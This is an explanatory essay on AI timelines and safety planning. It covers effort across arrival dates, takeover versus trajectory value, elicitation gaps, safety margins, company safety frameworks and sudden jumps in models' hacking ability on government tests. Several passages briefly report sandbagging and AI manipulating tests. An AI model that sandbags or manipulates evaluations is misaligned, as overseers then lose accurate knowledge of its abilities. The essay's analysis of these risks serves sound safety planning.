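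Other kinds of work are worth more if done early. Ord's examples were checking that the effort is heading in the right direction, training people, improving organisations and recruiting. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because it has many stages that must be done in order, though Ord was least sure about this reason.

Ord's advice assumed a long wait because the survey he relied on had a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers, which was 25 to 35 years away at the time. For someone whose median is now 2030, most of the reason to postpone the research no longer applies, because there is little time to let a movement grow first.

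Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave the main argument for the opposite emphasis. Many people will be able to work on AI that arrives in fifty years, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon. With logarithmic returns, the value of extra work falls in proportion to the total that everyone will eventually do. Cotton-Barratt therefore compared AI within 20 years with AI in the 50 years after that by multiplying three ratios, and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates:

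- probability of early arrival compared with later arrival: 0.22
- relevance of today's work to early arrival compared with later arrival: 1.5
- total work that later arrival would receive compared with early arrival: 10

These median estimates multiply to 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival. A second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to a field today leaves it 1% larger permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that later arrival had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work on later arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

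Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates also varied widely. In the first model, multiplying everyone's lowest figures gives 0.12 and multiplying everyone's highest gives 153, although probably nobody held all the extreme views at once. The safest conclusion was that an unusually good opportunity for one period is often better than an ordinary opportunity for the other.

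Cotton-Barratt's early period runs until 2035, and many forecasters now think arrival by then is at least as likely as arrival later. A probability ratio of 1 would raise the two results to 15 and 3, so work on early arrival would come out ahead in both models. But people have done far more work on early arrival since 2015. This reduces its advantage from neglect, though nobody has measured by how much.

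### Three arrival dates compared

People who want to concentrate on early arrival usually add that it is more dangerous than late arrival. If AI improves very quickly, weaker AI systems that people trust may be unable to monitor the stronger ones. Because the danger is greater, good work could remove more risk.

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor replied that this leaves out half the calculation. They compared three dates by which AI might do all AI research without people.

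| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading American companies | Probably someone in the United States, perhaps a new company or the government | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Society | Much as it is now, with no binding treaties on advanced AI | Has had about ten years to get used to AI like today's | Has used AI throughout the economy for years |
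| Later progress | Probably very fast | Probably slower | Probably slower still, with time to use human-level AI workers |

MacAskill and Taylor then separated two ways of doing good. The first is to make an AI takeover less likely, and the second is to make the future better if no takeover happens:

- takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover
- trajectory impact = improvement in that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

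Preventing a takeover is worth less if the surviving world is likely to go badly for some other reason. To estimate how much less, each of them guessed the world's chance of passing four further tests on the way to a future close to the best possible. The figures are for 2027, 2035 and 2045, in that order.

| Test | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
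| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They think their values through and can bargain with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

The future is worth about 30% more on the middle timeline than on the short one by Taylor's figures, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. In the note, it is also worth 55% to 90% more on the middle timeline than on the long one, but the 90% comes from a multiplication error. Taylor's four numbers for 2045 multiply to 0.16, and the note gives 0.14. Correcting this lowers the top of the range to about 75%.

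Taylor's reasoning about the first test explains why the middle date comes out best. For 2027, she gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a 22% chance of a coup there if it does. Together these add about 19 percentage points of risk, while China adds only five. By 2045 the American risk falls to about two points, but China adds 25, because Taylor gave China a 50% chance of gaining such an advantage and thought extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time. A reader who thinks that last estimate is too high, or the 22% chance of an American coup too low, has good reason to rate the long timeline better than Taylor did.

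The estimate gives a break-even point for anyone trying to prevent a takeover. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 has more leverage on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points if it arrives then. This comparison deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. If 2035 is two and a half times as likely as 2027, as in the funder's example above, the person would have to cut the 2027 risk by 3.3 to 3.8 points for the early date to be the better choice.

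MacAskill and Taylor thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass the break-even point. If AI arrives by 2027, skilled people will be in short supply, and this group needs no training. Money is harder to use quickly, because new organisations take time to build and few existing ones could absorb tens of billions of dollars. Funders can also let their resources grow. The effective altruism community, which pays for much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. If progress is slower, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that can do research at a human level. The note therefore recommends that funders think mostly about dates closer to 2035.

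MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or helping the public reason well, aim at about 2045. Such work matters only if there is no AI takeover, which they think is less likely when society has had longer to prepare. For example, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% on the short timeline and 90% on the long one, the same improvement would be worth one and a half times as much on the long timeline. However, the AI safety community has close ties with today's leading companies and could lose its influence if governments or Chinese companies take the lead. Today's AI may also be unusually safe because it learns so much about human values from human writing, and the first dangerous systems are more likely to resemble it if they arrive early.

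Both authors admitted that these numbers are guesses. They had expected the long timeline to have the best future, and wrote that estimating on a different day could have put the short one first. MacAskill's totals are about a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because he has a much stricter idea of good values. The advantage of 30% to 50% is also small compared with the other quantities in the calculation, and doubling the probability of early arrival would more than cancel it. The distinction between removing risk and having a future worth saving is more useful than the figures, and someone who rejects all of them can still use it.

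### Hedging and betting

Ord's later essay, *Broad Timelines*, addresses the same choice for someone who does not know which arrival date is right. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. Betting means acting as if AI will certainly come early. In the funder's example, spending 32% of the budget on a 20% chance of early arrival is a hedge, and spending nearly all of it would be a bet.

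In the Forethought essay, Ord urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly and may have started to bet, though he is unsure because it is hard to see everything they do.

A plan designed for 2028 can assume roughly the same leaders, companies and technology as today. By 2035, Ord points out, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, and the leading AI companies may have collapsed when a stock-market bubble burst. Restrictions on chip exports may have helped China by giving it 13 years to build its own chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its advanced chips. Unemployment above 10% could make strict AI laws popular. People who warned about AI could have lost their audience because nothing dramatic had happened yet. Ord concludes that planners should be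 less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now, and spend less time following daily AI news.

More time also makes slow projects possible. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, including writing, publishing and waiting for readers. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving first. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and is the better choice if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. On Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution, a five-year project begun in December 2026 has a 54% chance of being too late, so it would have to do about 2.2 times as much good as the quick project.

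Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His examples include AI governance, which was barely a field when Allan Dafoe described it to him ten years earlier and now employs hundreds of people, and Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities and which now has over 10,000 members. These are famous successes, and most new movements and fields achieve far less. Ord also accepts that neglect can matter more than the chance of finishing too late, which favours work that pays off now.

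In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that people would avoid preparing for early AI because they would look silly if it came late. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes the same fear leading people to avoid slow projects, because they would feel like a "chump" if AI arrived first. In both cases the regret is real, but it is weak evidence of whether the decision was good.

Ord suggests that people specialise, so that someone prepares for each plausible date but no one has to prepare for them all. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that a European AI project is pointless if AI is two years away but might be the most important thing to work on if AI is ten years away. Todd made a similar argument about careers in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A senior government official can influence what happens next year, while a new graduate may do more good by first spending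 several years learning.

### Work that is useful at more than one date

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord's essay that most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thought work on early arrival had more leverage, because early arrival is riskier and because people can aim their work better at a world that has changed less. He also argued that work for early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, which tends to be less true the other way around.

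Carryover of work between dates can change the split a lot. Suppose work for one date is 20% as useful at any later date and useless at any earlier one. With the funder's probabilities and leverages, the best shares are then 47% for early arrival, 53% for the middle date and nothing for late arrival, which benefits enough from work for the earlier dates. If work is also 20% as useful at earlier dates, the shares are 30%, 67% and 3%. The one-way transfer that Greenblatt describes therefore raises the early share by about half compared with transfer in both directions.

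The calculation assumes that one kind of work can replace another. That is reasonable for a better way to monitor AI systems, which engineers could use in 2027 and improve until 2040. It is a bad assumption for work that takes years to prepare. A set of emergency plans cannot replace a politician who needs 15 years to reach high office, and MacAskill and Taylor warn that people sometimes lose something by postponing such work. Greenblatt's argument is therefore much more useful for deciding what technical researchers should do than for showing that nobody should start slow projects.

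The counterargument Greenblatt found most persuasive is that more people should prepare for late arrival if much of the effort should go into improving the future instead of preventing a takeover, and if work on improving the future has more leverage on long timelines. He doubted both premises but was very unsure. Critics also object that belief in early arrival encourages companies to race, which would be a harm even if all the work done for early arrival were just as useful for late arrival.

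### Matching the work to the date

Most of these suggestions come from MacAskill and Taylor or from Ord.

| Arrival | Work that suits it |
|---|---|
| Within about two years | Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques; research and policy work by people who already know the field |
| Mid-2030s | New research organisations; training new researchers; books; PhDs; recruiting students; supporting candidates for junior political office |
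| 2040s | Many of the same slow projects; AI safety research in China; new academic fields; institutions for a world with little paid work |
| Any of these | Technical research that also trains people; checking which problems matter most; money and influence that their owners can use quickly |

Money belongs in the last row only if someone can spend it in time. A fund that can pay existing teams within weeks is useful at every date, but savings are no help in 2027 if it takes ten years to find good projects for them. The choice of investments also involves a guess about timing. Shares in today's leading AI companies suit early arrival, because a later date leaves more time for a crash or for new companies to overtake them.

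Work in one row can also conflict with work in another. A group that wins influence by supporting the current government's AI policy may do well if AI arrives within two years, but it may lose that influence after an election. Work in the last row suits every arrival date and is less exposed to this risk, but a community that did only such work would miss the best opportunities for each date.

### The split after the late 2026 forecasts

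In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. On that forecast, early arrival is much more likely than the 20% in the worked example. Ord gives less than a 10% chance of transformative AI, a more demanding milestone, by the end of that year. If we ignore the difference between the milestones and weight the two views equally, the chance of early arrival is roughly 30%.

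If the other two dates keep their relative odds and the leverages stay at 3, 2 and 1, the shares become 44% for early arrival, 43% for the middle date and 13% for late arrival. But in December 2026 only about 13 months remain before the end of 2027, and many useful projects take longer. If this halves the leverage of early arrival, its share falls to 28%, slightly less than in the original example. A forecast of earlier arrival therefore justifies moving effort towards early work only if people can still find early work worth doing.

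Officials, experienced researchers and existing safety teams can most easily find work that would help if AI arrives early, so the new forecasts should affect them most. A funder can help by paying those teams to expand now. Founding an institute that needs three years to hire its staff would probably waste money if the goal is to be ready by 2027, but it might still be worthwhile for the mid-2030s.

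AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts about every three months, which is too often to redesign a whole programme of work each time. It makes more sense to use each update to decide where new money goes and which projects people take on next. Slow projects already under way should continue unless the chance of finishing too late has grown enough to make a quicker project better. A funder who closes a half-built research group after one forecast may want it back after the next, and would have to rebuild it with less time left.

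## How capable to assume early systems are

A safeguard that is ready in time can still fail if an AI is more capable than the safeguard's designers assumed. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume almost unlimited ability, including private nanotechnology. Nobody can write a release policy or build a monitoring system on that assumption, so companies and governments mostly rely on tests. They can plan for the abilities that tests have shown, or for those that tests have failed to rule out.

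### Moving the burden of proof

A company that plans for demonstrated ability keeps ordinary safeguards on a new model until someone shows that it is dangerous, while a company that plans for ability it cannot exclude applies stricter safeguards until someone shows that the model does not need them. The choice matters only when a model is neither plainly harmless nor plainly dangerous, and by 2025 this was true of the leading models with respect to biological weapons.

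In October 2024, Anthropic shifted the burden of proof in its safety policy. It replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from" the danger thresholds, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). When Anthropic announced its protections for Claude Opus 4, it explained that a model gets the higher standard if it reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it.

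A model that passes a safety test may still be dangerous. Suppose a company tests 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The test misses 30% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Six dangerous models and 72 harmless ones then pass, so a model that passes has a one in 13 chance of being dangerous. If a better test misses only 5% of the dangerous models and still wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, the chance falls to one in 73.

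Stricter safeguards are worth applying when the probability that a model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm they would prevent if it is, exceeds their cost. For a model that passes the weaker test, that harm must be more than 13 times the cost, and for one that passes the better test, more than 73 times. Planning for demonstrated ability is therefore reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct, but it is a poor rule for weapons that could kill thousands of people, particularly if the tests often miss dangerous abilities.

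### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with better tools, prompting or training. Because of this gap, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its test results as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

The same document contains an accidental example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, on questions about dangerous pathogens and molecular biology. During the tests the product apparently changed. It began answering after about 15 seconds instead of carrying out long chains of searches and reasoning, and it scored lower than o3, an older model. On ten other questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. Someone who saw only the pathogen and molecular biology scores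 would have concluded that the new system was weaker.

A model can also score zero when it needs only a little help to succeed. OpenAI asked several models to break into a simulated online shop. None succeeded when given only the goal, or the goal and a rough plan, but o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent all did so reliably when given part of the solution as code. This result overstates what the models could do alone, but a skilled criminal could supply some of the missing work.

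Tests can also make a model look too capable. A model that can browse the web may find the answers to a test instead of working them out. OpenAI lowered o3's score on one laboratory-protocol test after removing more of this contamination. So a tester should correct for known errors in both directions before adding any margin.

Testers can narrow the gap in several ways. They can use a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals give little information about a model's capabilities, and a thief who copies the weights may be able to train the refusals away. They can give the model tools and extra training, and spend about as much effort as a determined attacker would. They can also count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in many attempts. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12, the number of attempts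 OpenAI allowed on its hacking challenges.

Giving a model extra attempts at a test does not help if it deliberately does badly. OpenAI says it is still developing tests for this behaviour, called sandbagging, and Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

#### How far below the danger level to set a warning

Whatever gap remains, a developer can allow for it by setting a warning level below the level at which a model would be dangerous. The distance between the two is the safety margin. It has to cover the remaining elicitation gap, the progress that models make before the next test, and the progress they make while the developer installs stronger safeguards:

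margin = elicitation gap × growth before the next test × growth while safeguards are installed

For hacking, there is an estimate of the growth rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, thought the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Suppose better elicitation would double the task length a model can manage, and safeguards take two months to install. The danger level must then be this many times the warning level:

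| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Six months | 4.0 | 6.5 |

A developer that tested every six months and relied on the November estimate would have set the warning level at a quarter of the danger level, but the later estimate implied a warning level of less than a sixth. Each number in the formula should be a best estimate, because the extra margins from cautious values multiply. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it does not protect against a sudden jump.

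### Two decisions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which no earlier model had needed. The threshold for these protections was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on several weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Experts who probed Opus 4 found its behaviour more concerning, and some outside testers thought it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and was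 still investigating.

Anthropic had decided to strengthen the protections on its next top model, Opus 4, before it knew whether the model needed them, partly to practise using them. The main measure was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read the conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic expected the classifiers to need only a moderate amount of extra computing power and to block legitimate questions sometimes. Approved users could get exemptions. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, and kept the option of removing the new protections if Opus 4 proved not to need them.

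Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the upgrade that Epoch AI's forecasters had given a 30% chance. "High" meant that the system could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of this, and its test results were mixed:

- On practical laboratory questions that are hard to answer without experience, ChatGPT agent beat the 63% score of an expert at the 80th percentile but not the experts' combined 80%.
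- On fixing faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert's 42%.
- In sessions run by outside specialists, it gave no significant help in designing new biological threats.
- Seven biosecurity experts found that it could save users days of research, but also that its errors could cost someone with some experience months of work and thousands of dollars.

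OpenAI's main argument was that small improvements add up. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and if each new model is only slightly better than the last, there may never be one test that shows a model crossing it. A company that waits for a dramatic result could go well past the threshold without noticing. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) was unsure whether the system could help a novice cause severe harm but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

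OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons, and to avoid detailed instructions on biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Two other AI systems checked every conversation. On the hardest prompts that expert testers could devise, the trained model alone gave a safe answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% for o4-mini. The remaining 12% depended on the other safeguards. The restrictions could also deny vaccine researchers detailed help with legitimate work. OpenAI was building a programme to give approved scientists more access.

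#### What later evidence showed

Neither company has settled whether its precaution was necessary. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it again chose a High rating in biology and repeated that it had no definitive evidence. When announcing a new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

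Anthropic wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost to the company. It is still unclear how likely Opus 4 was to be dangerous, but the harm could have been enormous and the protections were affordable, so Anthropic's decision looks sound. OpenAI's probably does too. However, a cautious rating helps only if real safeguards come with it. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's review of the release, notes that OpenAI's security standard for "High" models is vague and that outsiders can hardly check whether the company meets it.

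### A precaution confirmed within a month

In August 2026 OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking, and this time better evidence came quickly. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's danger thresholds, has a level above High called Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

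OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, its then-unreleased model, met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of striking test results. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for that confirmation would have meant 25 more days of work on Astra under weaker controls.

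The precautions were more burdensome than in 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra was only part of the reason for these measures, because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

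OpenAI acted before it had proof, but Astra already had the ability by then. Planners outside the company should assume that the developer of the most capable existing model may not have finished testing it.

### Margins in the current frameworks

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective computation between a model that passed its tests and the danger threshold. Anthropic uses ninefold growth a year as an example of normal progress, and at that rate the buffer would last almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, it would last about five.

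The company has since replaced most of these numbers with judgements.

| | 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from danger | Sixfold buffer | A case that the model is "sufficiently far" away | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Effort to bring out abilities | 1% of computing power | As much as likely attackers would make | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
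| Timing | Every three months | After a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months of other improvements | Risk reports every three to six months, and extra analyses of much more capable models |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Do not train or deploy | Delay in certain circumstances, depending on competitors |

Anthropic explained the 2024 changes by saying that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods, and that the science was too immature to say exactly how large the buffer should be. Both are fair points, but a longer interval between tests calls for a larger margin, and Anthropic removed the fixed buffer in the same revision. The requirement for an affirmative case was stricter than the old rule in principle, but how strict it is in practice depends on what the company accepts as "sufficiently far".

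The 2026 policy loosened the commitment itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. It now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. If it has a clear lead, it commits to delaying its most capable models until it has a strong argument that they are safe. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

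Some requirements have become tighter. Anthropic must now publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This rule covers risks that arise because the model might pursue harmful aims of its own or because it automates research. An outside expert must also review the reports on Anthropic's most capable models if the public versions leave out important information.

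OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds, but OpenAI has not published how far its models are from them. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to release very capable models until it had "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm. For Critical models, it must also have safeguards in place during development. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it needed to be and had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had to work out much of that response when a Critical model was already in its research systems. It was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

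In practice, OpenAI has been more cautious than its written rules require. It rated ChatGPT agent High because the system was close to the threshold. Bloomberg reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). A company can drop this kind of unwritten caution more easily than a safety margin written into its rules.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under European and Californian law, uses computing-power thresholds, so a legal duty can apply before any test has shown a dangerous ability. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under EU rules OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training makes the model more capable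 or new connections to other software make it riskier. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so the safety margin has to cover at least that much growth.

### A jump from no successes to all of them

Tests at AISI in 2026 show how badly a margin based on steady growth can fail. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

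AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI expected it to last "for a lot longer" than it did. In December the institute published the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
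|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault in the equipment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models in some ways. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company with alert security staff would be harder to attack. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was only $168 a run, so an attacker with an unrestricted copy could afford many attempts, and planners should not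 assume that only states could pay for such attacks.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the jump. At the usual 95% confidence level, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is at least 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its failures would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 22% at the same level.

No margin based on Zero Energy alone would have given a warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on it. A model that scores zero could be close to succeeding or far from it. Easier tests are more informative because weaker models get some points on them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several kinds of challenges. The last column shows how many times higher the newer model scored.

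| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws, easy | 14% | 63% | 4.5 |
| Finding unknown flaws, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Finding unknown flaws, hard | 17% | 39% | 2.3 |
| Complete simulated attacks | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |

Suppose a developer had known in advance that a model with GPT-6 Astra's scores would be dangerous. If the developer had set a warning level at half of those scores, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached it on only one of the four tests, the medium challenges, where it would have exactly matched the level. Sol would have reached a level set at a third of Astra's scores on every test except the easy challenges, and a level set at a fifth on all four. A margin of two would therefore have been unreliable, while a margin of about five would have more than covered this jump.

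That answer relies on hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which scores would go with a Critical model. It also comes from a single jump, and the next could be larger. Neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges, so a developer who tracked only those would again have seen only zeros. A sensible policy would combine graded tests with a margin of at least five and use the warning to start more thorough testing and prepare safeguards before the next model is trained. A low warning level is practical if crossing it leads to preparation instead of an immediate ban.

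OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, one level below Critical, which meant the model needed safeguards before release. Despite that rating, OpenAI was unprepared for the next model, whose Critical level required safeguards during development as well. If a High rating had required OpenAI to have those safeguards ready before training a successor, the company might have avoided some of the delays in August.

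Organisations that might be attacked cannot rely on the developer's safeguards, since an attacker may get round them or use another model. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The right planning assumption for these organisations is the model's ability with its safeguards off, even though most users will never have access to that version.

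### If nothing can be ruled out

Read strictly, "we cannot rule it out" would justify restricting any model, because no finite set of tests can prove that an ability is absent. A critic can always suggest another tool or a cleverer prompt. A company could also use the phrase to keep a useful model for itself, or a government could use it to block a competitor's model.

The companies have not applied the rule that broadly. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4 did not come close to the ASL-3 thresholds and that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology but below High in hacking, where the agent did about as well as o3. In each case the company judged the evidence good enough to exclude the more dangerous level without requiring certainty.

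The restrictions were also narrow. Anthropic's classifiers blocked extended help with biological weapons and almost nothing else. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for giving ChatGPT agent a High rating without definitive evidence, and considered this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies.

These replies work less well as models improve. Once every leading model passes the quick biology tests, "cannot rule it out" applies to all of them and no longer distinguishes one from another. The precautions have also been hard to withdraw. Anthropic kept the option of removing ASL-3 from Opus 4 in 2025, but by July 2026 its policy was to keep or strengthen those protections. It also admits that its own uncertainty makes a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A company may take precautions against a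 danger it cannot rule out, but it will find it harder to persuade a competitor to do the same.

More burdensome restrictions should therefore require more evidence. A small chance of serious danger is enough to justify a classifier that uses moderate computing power and occasionally blocks a biologist's question. Halting a company's largest training run, or denying everyone access to a model, requires a larger chance or a much worse possible outcome. Whoever imposes either kind of restriction should name a test result that would lead them to lift it. If no result would do so, testing the model again would be pointless, and the case for the restriction would have to rest on something other than that model's abilities.

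## How fast to assume progress will go, and what should change the plan

The speed of progress after the first capable AI systems arrive determines how many chances people have to notice a problem and fix it. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new system, work out what is wrong and correct it. The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task. That leaves time for six rounds of correction. There would be time for 40 if the same progress took ten years, and for none if it took two months.

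### Sudden jumps and continuous progress

Planners who assume a sudden jump, like the designer in Yudkowsky's table who allows for a takeoff of weeks or hours, need every important safeguard to work the first time. Those who assume continuous progress can try safeguards on weaker systems, learn from the failures and leave some problems for later.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) assumes that AI's general capabilities will not jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The company can therefore prepare for the abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale, and put off the problems of much more powerful systems.

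DeepMind also assumed that AI might speed up AI research, so progress can be continuous relative to its inputs and still be very fast by the calendar. For example, at the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic treats as normal, the fourfold increase that called for new tests under its 2024 policy takes 7.6 months. At twice the speed it takes 3.8 months, so testers have half as long to deal with an increase of the same size.

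Particular skills can also jump while general capability improves continuously, as happened on AISI's hardest hacking test. Planners can reasonably assume continuity when choosing which safeguards to research, since a method that works on this year's systems has a fair chance of working on slightly better ones. The assumption is riskier when they are deciding how many testers to hire or how long a review may take.

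Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how fast AI is progressing. Sarma and colleagues point out that capabilities could grow quickly inside a company while spreading slowly through the economy, so outsiders would see little until the company released something. The companies hold the best evidence, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes.

### What METR found at Anthropic

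In late 2026 Anthropic let outsiders from METR see some of that evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

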